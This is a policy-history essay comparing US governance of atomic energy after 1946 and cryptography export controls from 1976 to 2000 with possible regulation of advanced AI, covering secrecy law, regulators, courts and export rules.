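The United States has already governed one technology that officials saw both as decisive in a contest with a rival and as dangerous in itself. After an American bomb destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, few people needed persuading that atomic energy was a matter of survival. Congress gave the government a near monopoly over atomic energy and made much of the knowledge about it secret. By the late 1970s, courts, a separate safety regulator and ordinary congressional committees had firm control over civilian nuclear power but much weaker control over nuclear weapons.

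### The fight over the 1946 Act

Wartime secrecy had kept Congress almost entirely out of atomic policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), officials hid the Manhattan Project's money in other agencies' budgets, and four committee chairmen approved it on behalf of the rest of Congress. In October 1945 the War Department tried to keep atomic energy under military influence in peacetime. It drafted a bill to create a powerful commission whose leaders would be hard for the president to dismiss, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it.

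Many of the scientists who had built the bomb organized against the May-Johnson bill. They had tolerated military control during the war but now wanted to exchange ideas freely. *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, notes that they particularly disliked the bill's penalty of ten years in prison for security violations. President Truman backed the bill at first but privately withdrew his support, partly because it gave the military too much power at the expense of his own.

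Senator Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat, held wide-ranging hearings and introduced a rival bill for civilian control on December 20, 1945. Time reported that the Senate passed it by voice vote on June 1, 1946, after little more than two hours of debate. The House was more divided. Representative Clare Boothe Luce described members as "torn between a distaste for the vast dictatorial domestic powers" of the new commission and a fear for national security without it. The House passed the bill on July 20 with 79 members opposed. The House version put a military representative on the commission, but Time reported that the House backed down in talks with the Senate. Papers Past's *United States Action*, a press report from that week, reported that a congressman from Iowa still warned that the bill was setting the stage for "the first Munich of World War III." Truman signed the bill into law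 on August 1.

Almost everyone in this dispute agreed that the bomb was an exceptional threat, but that agreement did not settle who should control it. The executive also went through Congress, which argued for ten months before voting for the exceptional powers.

### What the Act created

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five civilians whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission owned all fissionable material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, and every plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb. A company that wanted to use atomic energy needed a license, and the AEC had to report to Congress on the proposed use and wait 90 days before issuing one. In practice the law ruled out a commercial nuclear industry.

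The armed forces kept some influence over nuclear policy. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to propose a military liaison body, according to the Nuclear Museum. The final Act required the AEC to consult this body, the Military Liaison Committee, on military matters. If the committee objected to a decision, the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy could take the dispute to the president. Some supporters of civilian control soon thought the AEC was too deferential. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* quotes a 1948 letter in which the physicist Louis Ridenour accused the AEC of avoiding anything "unpalatable to ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces."

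The Act also created a legal category called restricted data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the AEC decided that publication would do no harm. Government information normally becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data could be secret from the moment somebody thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret." The scientists had objected to ten-year sentences in the military's bill, but the civilian law that replaced it allowed the death penalty for disclosing restricted data with intent to injure the United States.

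Finally, the Act set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. Every bill on atomic energy went to this committee, and the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed." It was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation. When the House and Senate passed different versions of its bills, its own members negotiated the final text. From 1951, the AEC also had to submit certain plans to the committee and wait 30 days before carrying them out, which gave Congress a chance to block them. This requirement first applied to exchanges of secret data with other countries.

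The committee shared little of what it knew. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years, but he did not learn how many atomic weapons the military had, or where they were, until he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. Most members of Congress therefore had very little control over atomic policy, even though Congress had gained a great deal.

In the 1950s the committee repeatedly pressed the AEC to move faster, and it did not use this control mainly for restraint. The Congressional Research Service reports that observers credit the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, and that its members shared a commitment to nuclear power.

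### Why the Baruch Plan failed

While Congress was debating domestic control, the United States proposed putting the world's most dangerous atomic activities under an international authority. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations on June 14, 1946, with what may be the best-known macrosecuritizing statement of the century. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) quotes its opening: "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead."

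The authority would have controlled the materials from the uranium mine onward and inspected every country, and no state could have used its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would have given up its bombs only after these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and it refused to give up the veto or accept such intrusive inspection. At the end of December, the UN's atomic commission endorsed the American plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

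Sears reads this outcome as a victory of national security over human security. Both governments put their own protection first, but each also had a practical reason to distrust the other's proposal. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb program while the United States kept its weapons. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check for a secret Soviet program. Even if both governments had sincerely believed that humanity was in danger, they would still have had to settle who should go first.

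### One agency to promote and regulate

In 1954 Congress opened atomic energy to private companies, by 231 votes to 154 in the House and 57 to 28 in the Senate. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) finds that the country had no urgent need for the electricity. Officials mostly feared falling behind Britain and, above all, the Soviet Union. AEC commissioner Thomas Murray warned in 1953 that "power hungry countries" would drift toward the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race." President Eisenhower and others also wanted to show that atomic energy could do some good.

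The new law required the AEC to encourage a nuclear industry, protect the public from it, and continue making weapons. Walker, official historian of the agency that later took over the AEC's safety work, calls these duties "in many respects inseparable and incompatible." Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the benefits of atomic energy at birth.

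A reactor near Detroit showed how this affected decisions. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it consumes. The AEC's outside safety advisers concluded that there was too little information to be sure it could run at that site without endangering the public. The AEC's staff was more optimistic. While the application was still pending, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss let slip to a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

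Murray was uneasy enough to disclose the advisers' conclusions to Congress. The AEC then offered the Joint Committee a copy of the advisers' report only if the committee would keep it confidential, and refused to give one to the governor of Michigan. In August the AEC approved construction by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily approve construction before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program." Labor unions challenged the permit, and the Supreme Court sided with the AEC in 1961. The reactor, Fermi 1, had a partial meltdown in October 1966 but did not release dangerous amounts of radiation.

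Rivalry created a sense of urgency that made a regulator lenient, which looks like strong support for the critics of security framing. But rivalry did not determine which policy the government chose. In 1956 two Democrats, Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore, proposed that the AEC build six pilot reactors itself because Britain and the Soviet Union were pulling ahead. Strauss wanted private companies to do the work, and his side won narrowly. Both sides wanted to win the race, but they disagreed over the familiar question of public or private power.

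The dispute over the Detroit reactor also produced the first real reform. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, wrote a bill that gave the safety advisers their own legal status, made their reports on license applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them in 1957 because Anderson had attached them to legislation it badly wanted.

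### The accident study and the liability cap

The AEC wanted insurance for the industry. Private insurers would cover up to $60 million per reactor, far more than any other American industry could get, but companies feared that an accident could cost much more. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a reactor in Illinois unless the government helped.

In March 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study of the worst accident that might happen at a large reactor. WASH-740 described such an accident as very unlikely, but estimated that one about 30 miles from a big city in unfavorable weather could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage.

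That August, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover to the private $60 million and capped the industry's total liability at the combined $560 million. The cap was 8 percent of the worst-case property damage in WASH-740. Walker says Anderson chose the $500 million figure "rather arbitrarily," to avoid giving the industry a blank check. Congress could vote more money after a disaster, but victims would have no right to it.

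The act gave victims of a smaller accident a better chance of being paid, but it removed liability as a restraint on companies for damage above $560 million. The AEC and the Joint Committee accepted this because they thought there would otherwise be no industry to regulate.

The AEC was selective about what it disclosed. In 1964 and 1965, a Brookhaven team studied the larger reactors that companies were then planning and found that the worst accident could kill as many as 45,000 people. The AEC did not publish this work until 1973.

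### Fallout and the 1963 treaty

Nuclear weapons tests were a more immediate danger than reactors. On March 1, 1954, a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive fallout contaminated inhabited islands and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The AEC waited until February 1955 to publish a full account of how far such fallout could spread. In 1957, its booklet advised people living near the Nevada test site not to worry about fallout.

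AEC officials usually compared the average dose from fallout with natural radiation, which made the risk to any one person look tiny. Critics such as the chemist Linus Pauling multiplied the risk by the number of people exposed. If, for example, fallout gave each American a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer, hardly anyone would notice the risk, but it would mean 1,700 deaths in a population of 170 million. Both descriptions are accurate, but the AEC was responsible for the tests and so had a reason to prefer the comparison with natural radiation.

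The controversy made radiation a political issue and led to tighter rules for civilian industry. Expert committees lowered their recommended limits, and the AEC adopted the new ones from January 1961. The limits were an average of 5 rem a year for workers, 0.5 for individual members of the public and an average of 0.17 for large populations. Citizens also began to object to particular reactors, and their protests helped stop projects in New York City and on the California coast near the San Andreas fault.

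On August 5, 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Senate approved it on September 24 by 80 votes to 19. The treaty was motivated both by concern about fallout and by the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both superpowers the year before. It dealt very well with fallout, which harmed the superpowers' own citizens, but did much less about the arms race. Both superpowers kept the weapons they wanted against each other and continued testing underground, and the United States conducted most of its nuclear tests after 1963.

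### Courts, a new regulator and the end of the Joint Committee

Reactor orders rose so quickly in the late 1960s that the AEC could not keep up. Between 1965 and 1970 its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent and its caseload by about 600 percent. The new reactors were also much larger than any in operation. The AEC's experts could no longer assume that the concrete building around a reactor would contain a meltdown, so safety came to depend heavily on emergency cooling.

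In late 1970 and early 1971, the AEC tested emergency cooling on a small model and found that about 90 percent of the water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in important ways, so the result was not conclusive. But the AEC tried to keep the result from the public and even from the Joint Committee while it hurriedly wrote interim rules. When the news came out, the AEC had to hold hearings, which lasted 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. The final rule made only small, though important, changes to the interim one, so the AEC had lost a good deal of trust through secrecy that protected very little.

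State governments also tried to regulate nuclear plants. In 1969 Minnesota ordered a new plant to keep its radioactive releases to about 3 percent of what the AEC allowed. A federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that federal law preempted the state's limit, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision the next year. By then the AEC had responded to public criticism by proposing to cut permissible releases by a factor of about one hundred, which largely gave Minnesota the restraint it wanted.

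The most important court decision concerned the National Environmental Policy Act, which was not specific to atomic energy. President Nixon signed the act on January 1, 1970, and it required every federal agency to consider the environmental effects of its actions. The AEC feared that this would slow licensing, so it planned to rely on other agencies' environmental assessments and to discuss the subject at a hearing only if somebody raised it. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs reactors in Maryland, and on July 23, 1971, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the AEC's interpretation of the law "makes a mockery of the Act."

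The court required the AEC to examine the reactors' environmental effects for itself, which gave opponents something specific to challenge. It did not find the reactors unsafe or forbid the agency to license them. James Schlesinger, the AEC's new chairman, and his colleagues decided not to appeal. That October, Schlesinger told industry leaders that the AEC would no longer fight their political battles and would act as "a referee serving the public interest."

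Critics still thought that an agency could not properly regulate an industry it also promoted. The Joint Committee's staff had considered separate agencies in the 1950s and rejected the idea, mainly because too few qualified people were available to staff a pure regulator. That argument was much weaker by 1974 because the industry had grown. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). A second agency took over energy research and development.

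Caution was only one reason for splitting the Atomic Energy Commission. Nixon had asked for a new agency after the Arab oil embargo because he wanted reactors licensed faster. An independent regulator appealed both to people who distrusted nuclear power and to people who wanted more of it, which probably helped the law pass.

The Joint Committee lost its power more gradually. In 1974 the House gave another committee oversight of civilian nuclear energy, and two years later the advocacy group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry." On August 5, 1977, Congress voted to abolish it, and the law, Public Law 95-110, took effect on September 20. Officials still had to keep Congress "fully and currently informed," but the information now went to the ordinary committees of each house, where members skeptical of nuclear power could see much of what its supporters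 had seen.

### The *Progressive* case

The legal category of restricted data remained in force after the AEC and the Joint Committee were abolished. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had put the design together from public sources and interviews. The Department of Energy argued that the information was secret anyway, and in March Judge Robert Warren temporarily prohibited publication.

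In 1979, Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred *The Progressive* from publishing an article on hydrogen bomb design. American courts almost never stop a publication in advance, but Warren thought this case was different because wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war, whereas a delay would do the magazine much less harm. The government dropped the case in September after a newspaper in Madison printed a letter with similar information, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. No appeals court decided whether the government may suppress technical information a private citizen has worked out independently. Judges later took up related questions when programmers claimed a First Amendment right to publish encryption code.

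Because a court reviewed the government's claim, a security agency did not make the decision alone. But Judge Warren had to rely partly on secret evidence about what the article might reveal, and his order kept the article out of print for about six months. The definition of restricted data that Congress had written 33 years earlier could still override, at least temporarily, the protection against prior restraint, one of the strongest in American law.

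### How far atomic policy returned to ordinary politics

The changes are easier to see if civilian reactors and weapons are judged separately after 1971.

| Period | Venue | Stringency for developers | Reviewability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1954 | AEC and Joint Committee | Very high: no commercial industry | Low |
| 1954–1971 | AEC and Joint Committee, with public licensing hearings from 1957 | Moderate, and lower when rules threatened growth | Mixed |
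| 1971–1979, civilian reactors | AEC, then NRC, with courts and ordinary committees | High | High |
| 1971–1979, weapons | President, defense and energy officials, and committees of Congress | Limited mainly by treaty | Low |

Treating atomic energy as a security matter kept policy within Congress but concentrated control in a small group of members who had access to secret information and strongly favored expansion.

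The 1946 Act restrained private companies almost completely, but neither it nor the AEC did much to restrain the government, which was the main developer. If the government took over advanced AI, as some people want, the result could be similar, with tight control of everyone except the organization building the most dangerous systems.

Civilian nuclear power returned slowly to ordinary politics. Congress created an independent regulator 28 years after the first Atomic Energy Act and 11 years after the test ban. Commercial growth had put nuclear plants near people who could object to them, and a general environmental law let those people take their objections to court. Wider distrust of the government during the Vietnam War also helped. The return did not depend on the end of the Cold War or on proof that secrecy had been unnecessary. The same pressures hardly affected the weapons program,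 which had no license applications to contest and a better justification for its secrets.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The largest difference between the nuclear case and AI is ownership. The government had built the atomic industry, so in 1946 Congress could keep it public without taking away anyone's thriving business. Private companies now own the leading AI models and most of the computers that run them. A similar law for AI would mean nationalizing some of the world's most valuable companies. The government would have to compensate them, and they would resist.

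Private ownership also changes a regulator's incentives. The AEC was lenient partly because utilities were reluctant to build reactors, so it feared that strict rules would leave it with nothing to regulate. AI companies do not need encouragement to build, so an AI regulator could require a test without worrying that the industry would disappear, although it might still worry about losing ground to China.

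Atomic control also relied on scarce materials. A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes large, expensive plants. The 1946 Act let the AEC decide who received fissionable material, keep each recipient below the amount needed for a weapon, and take the material back from anyone who broke the safety rules. Model weights differ because a thief can copy them without removing the originals, and nobody can recall them after a public release.

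Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, because few companies can make them and inspectors can count them. But they also run ordinary software services, and developers keep finding ways to get more from each one. Controlling chips could slow the training of the largest models without preventing people from using or modifying models that already exist.

Secrecy would also be harder to impose on AI. The Manhattan Project's research was secret from the start, so Congress only had to decide how much to release. Much AI research is already public, and companies give customers access to their models' abilities. A "born secret" rule for AI would have to cover discoveries that students and hobbyists can make on their own, so it would probably produce many more cases like *The Progressive*'s.

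Scientists outside the government could measure fallout in milk and children's teeth and use the results to challenge official reassurances. Outside researchers can similarly test a released AI model, but not one that a company uses only internally. For internal models, the public would depend on the developer or the government for evidence, much as it depended on the AEC for the results of its cooling tests.

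## Export controls on cryptography, 1976 to 2000

Cryptography scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Private researchers and companies made advances in it that the government wanted to slow down, whereas in nuclear policy the government was the main developer of the dangerous technology. From the 1970s, security officials restrained these researchers and companies, while software companies, judges and civil-liberties groups tried to loosen the restraints.

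The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and decodes foreign communications and protects the American government's own. Its officials feared that published research would help foreign governments improve their codes or notice weaknesses in them. Outside researchers might also independently discover methods the United States was using.

### Encryption as a munition

Until the 1970s, almost all users of advanced cryptography were soldiers, diplomats and spies, so it made some sense to treat it as a weapon. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the State Department kept a Munitions List of goods that were "inherently military in character," whatever the buyer wanted them for. The list covered any device or software that could keep information secret. It also covered "technical data," so a researcher could need a license just to share an explanation.

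The Commerce Department had a separate list for dual-use goods. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter in a study of encryption policy, explains why companies much preferred that list.

| | Munitions List (State) | Commerce list |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | General, such as the national interest | Specific, such as likely diversion to a banned country |
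| Similar product available abroad | Officials may ignore it | Officials must consider it |
| Court review | No | Yes |

Before 1983, every export of encryption needed its own license from the State Department, with the NSA advising the department. A license normally named the foreign recipient and the permitted uses, and the exporter had to write those limits into the sales contract. Intelligence officials accepted that strong encryption would eventually spread but wanted to delay it. Licensing also gave them a chance to learn what companies were building and to influence it.

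No law limited the encryption that Americans could use at home. But American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and marketing and supporting two versions of a product was expensive, so many sold the weaker, exportable version everywhere. Netscape offered a browser with strong encryption in shops and one with weak encryption over the Internet, where foreigners could download it. Most Americans used the weak one because it was more convenient. An export rule thus lowered security inside the United States without Congress voting to do so.

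### What 40 bits could protect

An attacker without the key can try every possible one. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. In 1992 the government agreed to move mass-market software with 40-bit keys to the Commerce list. The National Research Council could not find an analytical reason for choosing 40 and thought it was probably a political compromise.

In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used an $83,000 graphics computer to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key. The computer tested about 830,000 keys a second. Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine that could test about 90 billion keys a second.

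| Key length | Possible keys | Full search by the student's computer | Full search by the 1998 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | About 2,750 years | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | About 700,000 years | 6.5 years |

On average, an attacker finds the key after trying half of the possible keys. Lengthening the key from 40 bits to 56 multiplies the work by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a search that takes 12 seconds at 40 bits takes about nine days at 56.

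In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which had 56-bit keys, for its unclassified data, and banks also used it widely. IBM had designed the original version with 128-bit keys, but the NSA persuaded the company that a shorter key was enough. Critics suspected the NSA of sabotage, although some of its other changes seem to have strengthened DES against an attack that few outsiders knew about.

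Because computers got faster every year, a fixed limit on key length became stricter in practice. A 40-bit product offered some protection in 1992 but almost none by 1998.

### The 1977 letter and the 1978 secrecy orders

In 1977, as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers was preparing a symposium with several papers on powerful new encryption methods, a member named Joseph Meyer sent it a letter warning that the presentations might break the arms export law. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only a home address. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982), the symposium went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that their universities would back them legally. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted alone, but the letter had frightened people because the rules were vague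 enough to make the threat believable.

The NSA could also use patent law. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 requires the Patent Office to keep an invention secret if the head of a defense agency believes disclosure would harm national security. In 1978 the office sent a secrecy order to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had invented an encryption device. Davida faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he told anyone but federal agents how it worked.

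Four other inventors received a secrecy order that April for a voice scrambler called the Phasorphone, which Time reported would cost about $100. They had already declined the NSA's offers of research contracts and then consulting work. Reason's *Data Privacy* recounts that the order did not state who wanted the secrecy or why.

Protests and press coverage, rather than any legal appeal, led the government to lift both secrecy orders within months. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, because the material was already public. But Inman had approved the Phasorphone order himself after the agency's reviewers disagreed, and said that in doubtful cases "we should err on the side of national security." *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, found that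 no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate, although one military patent board had requested more than 41,000 of them in 40 years.

### Voluntary review

Inman told the journal *Science* that the NSA would like powers similar to those of the Atomic Energy Commission, which could classify a private citizen's work. The House Committee on Government Operations found no "shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were already "born classified." But it warned that regulations or agreements could give them that status if Congress did not intervene.

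Research funding gave the NSA another way to influence what cryptographers published. In 1980 the agency told the National Science Foundation that publishing the results of two proposed projects could damage national security, and it offered to discuss funding them itself. One of the applicants, Leonard Adleman, did not want the NSA's money because he feared losing it if he refused to let the agency classify his work. The foundation funded Adleman but required him to report potentially sensitive results and let officials review them for up to 60 days before publication. MIT objected to similar terms for his colleague Ronald Rivest and negotiated different wording.

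Meanwhile, a group of academics and the NSA's general counsel considered how to handle research papers. They rejected compulsory review, partly because none of the academics had seen the secret evidence for it. They proposed instead that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when submitting them to journals. An author who disagreed with the agency could appeal to a five-member committee, whose advice nobody had to follow. Davida was the only member of the group to dissent, fearing that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

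By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with their authors. Davida's fear did not come true. The arrangement was still voluntary in 1996, when the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* reported few requests for changes and no apparent long-term harm to academic research.

Conditions favored a voluntary system. Wallerstein points out that the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewers were also experts. Even so, the NSA worried that one "blockbuster" paper could get past it. AI has far more researchers and papers, so reviewers would find such a paper much harder to catch.

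### Who should set civilian standards?

On September 17, 1984, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which extended the NSA's role to sensitive but unclassified information in government computers. The directive created a committee with 12 voting members from defense and intelligence agencies and 10 from civilian ones, and put the NSA's director in charge of carrying out its policy. An NSA official wrote in an internal memo that the agency had "engineered" the directive. The privacy group EPIC obtained the memo and posted it with its *Computer Security Act of 1987*.

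The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) records Representative Dan Glickman's objection that officials could avoid public notice and congressional oversight by labeling a regulation a national security directive. In October 1986, the president's national security adviser set new criteria for "sensitive but unclassified" information, which some people feared would apply to private contractors. His successor withdrew the policy in March 1987, after negotiations with the committees considering Glickman's bill.

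Congress passed the bill as the Computer Security Act of 1987. It assigned security standards for unclassified government systems to the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department that soon became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NSA would give technical advice. Only the president, acting personally, could overrule a standard, and had to notify two congressional committees and publish a notice.

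In 1989 NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum on working together. A group with three members from each agency would review proposed security techniques before they were made public. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the dispute to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and it could then go through the National Security Council to the president. NIST could not proceed in the meantime.

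Congress's audit office thought this gave the NSA more than an advisory role. In *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, Socolar (1989) said that the NSA could now ask the president to intervene before a standard existed, and that Congress might never hear of it. NIST replied that the procedure applied only to planned research. Socolar answered that the NSA could still seriously delay a project that NIST wanted.

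The 1987 act gave NIST authority but not the NSA's expertise, and the memorandum required NIST to ask for the NSA's help on all matters involving encryption algorithms. Rasser's proposed AI review agency could become similarly dependent on the NSA, because it would also grow out of a Commerce Department office and borrow NSA specialists. Their advice could gradually become a veto unless the agency had enough experts of its own to challenge it.

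### The Clipper chip and PGP

In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone that used DES. Officials worried that widespread use of such phones would defeat lawful wiretaps, so in April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip. It would encrypt calls, but the government could recover a stored copy of the key when it had legal authority to listen, an arrangement called key escrow. The NSA supplied the chip's algorithm and kept it classified, so the public could not examine it.

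NIST adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, although almost every written comment it received opposed the plan. Officials then used export rules to encourage key escrow. In 1995 they proposed loosening export limits on software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved party held copies of the keys. Congress had not required companies to make their products accessible to wiretaps, but companies that did could sell stronger products abroad.

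The government also investigated Philip Zimmermann, whose free program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) gave ordinary people strong encryption. PGP spread over the Internet after its release in 1991, and prosecutors considered whether publishing it there amounted to illegal export. They closed the case in 1996 without bringing charges, but other programmers still did not know whether they could legally post similar software.

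### Did the controls work?

The National Research Council found in 1996 that the controls had delayed the use of encryption abroad. A survey that critics often cited counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, but very few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary software, where most people would use it. Many standalone products were also poor, and one British program accepted a one-character key. American products were not necessarily better, since an amateur reviewer opened protected files from four of eight popular programs in less than two hours.

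Export controls did not reach some of the NSA's most important targets, because major powers wrote their own codes, some of which were practically unbreakable. It is also hard to say how much the controls slowed the spread of encryption abroad. Few people used encryption even in the United States, where it was legal, so lack of interest probably explained part of its slow spread elsewhere.

The controls also harmed security. Intruders apparently copied computer files at one multinational company's office in China. Encryption would have limited the damage, but export rules had hampered its use there because a Chinese company owned the site. Banks and other businesses needed protection from criminals and foreign spies, so national security was a reason both to restrict encryption and to spread it. The council's committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them.

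### A new department with similar powers

In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies had long wanted this, but Commerce wrote special rules that denied encryption some of the usual benefits of being on its export control list. The exemption for software that was already public or available from foreign sources did not cover encryption software. Officials still decided case by case whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline, and the rules did not allow an applicant to challenge the final decision in court.

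FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy But Not Gone* (1999) explains that a constitutional claim was almost the only way for an exporter to get a judge to consider a case. Programmers made that claim by arguing that their code was speech.

### Bernstein, Junger and code as speech

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish it. The department said he did, even for an academic paper explaining the idea. It dropped the requirement for the paper in June 1995, after Bernstein had sued. He had written Snuffle partly to protest the rules, which controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fixed-length output. He wanted to show how easily a programmer could turn a hash function into encryption.

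In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The case concerned source code, the version of a program that people write and read, which another program translates into the object code that a computer runs. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas in it. Judge Betty Fletcher replied that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and that its practical function does not remove its protection as speech.

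The license was therefore a prior restraint, as the order against *The Progressive* had been. Fletcher found that the export rules failed all three requirements from an earlier Supreme Court case about film censorship. A restraint must last only a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review it quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove the need for it. The government had at least gone to a judge in the *Progressive* case, whereas Bernstein had to bring the case himself.

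Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He compared encryption code to a tool and argued that most people who obtain it want to hide their messages, not read about mathematics. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules' effect on his own academic work but left them in force for everyone else. This distinction has some force, since a company that ships a million copies of a program is not doing scholarship. But his approach would have required each researcher to bring a separate case.

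The appeals court later withdrew its decision so that more judges could rehear the case (Politech mailing list, 2000). MTSU's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* therefore treats a lower court's 1997 decision in Bernstein's favor as the leading case on encryption and free speech.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Commerce officials told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing code, but that an electronic version might need a license. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), three Sixth Circuit judges agreed that the Constitution protects source code, but held that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it. The export rules had changed by then, and the judges sent the case back to the lower court without deciding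 whether the government had shown this.

### The rules of January 2000

The government had already begun relaxing its controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the government loosened the rules for 56-bit products in 1998 and retreated from its earlier demands for access to keys. In September 1999 the government announced that it would let companies export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review, except in countries it considered supporters of terrorism. Companies and privacy groups criticized the draft rules, and the final rules, issued in January 2000, were looser than the draft.

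The May 1999 ruling for Bernstein probably added pressure, but it can't be the main explanation, because the controls began to loosen earlier and kept loosening after the court withdrew the ruling. Commercial pressure was more constant. The technical review also let officials keep learning about new products after they had largely stopped trying to delay them.

### Security restraint without much review

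The balance between officials and exporters changed in stages.

| Period | Venue | Stringency for exporters | Reviewability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1991 | State Department, with NSA advice | High | Very low |
| 1992–1996 | State, with 40-bit software at Commerce | High, except for weak products | Low |
| 1996–1999 | Commerce, with NSA advice | Falling, but high for the strongest products | Low, apart from constitutional lawsuits |
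| From 2000 | Commerce | Low for most customers | Moderate: clearer public rules, but officials still review products |

Security framing clearly tightened the limits on private developers in this case, which is evidence against the view that it always loosens them. But the controls served the NSA's mission of reading foreign messages. They did not make encryption products safer for users, and often made them less safe.

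The controls became weaker as they moved to a civilian department, Commerce, which shows that more civilian control does not always bring stricter limits. The move itself may not have weakened them, because Commerce at first kept strict rules for the strongest products, and the spread of online business would have put pressure on any department to relax them.

### Would controls on model weights fail in the same way?

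Model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software but much harder to create. Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages, and one skilled person could write a useful encryption program from published mathematics. Training a frontier model takes a large data center, so officials have a few obvious sites to monitor before the weights leak or the developer releases them.

Foreign supply is a more serious problem for export controls on AI model weights than it was for controls on encryption. In 1996, customers had few good foreign alternatives to American software with built-in encryption. Foreign customers today can use Chinese open-weight models, so an American ban on exporting weights might delay them only by the few months those models lag behind American ones.

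Commercial pressure against export controls depends on what they restrict. Encryption was built into the product, so limiting its export directly reduced sales. A ban on exporting model weights would do little harm to AI companies that sell only online access, and would mainly hurt those that release their weights. A limit on foreign access, such as the one the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic in 2026, threatens revenue immediately, so it is likely to meet the kind of opposition that encryption controls did.

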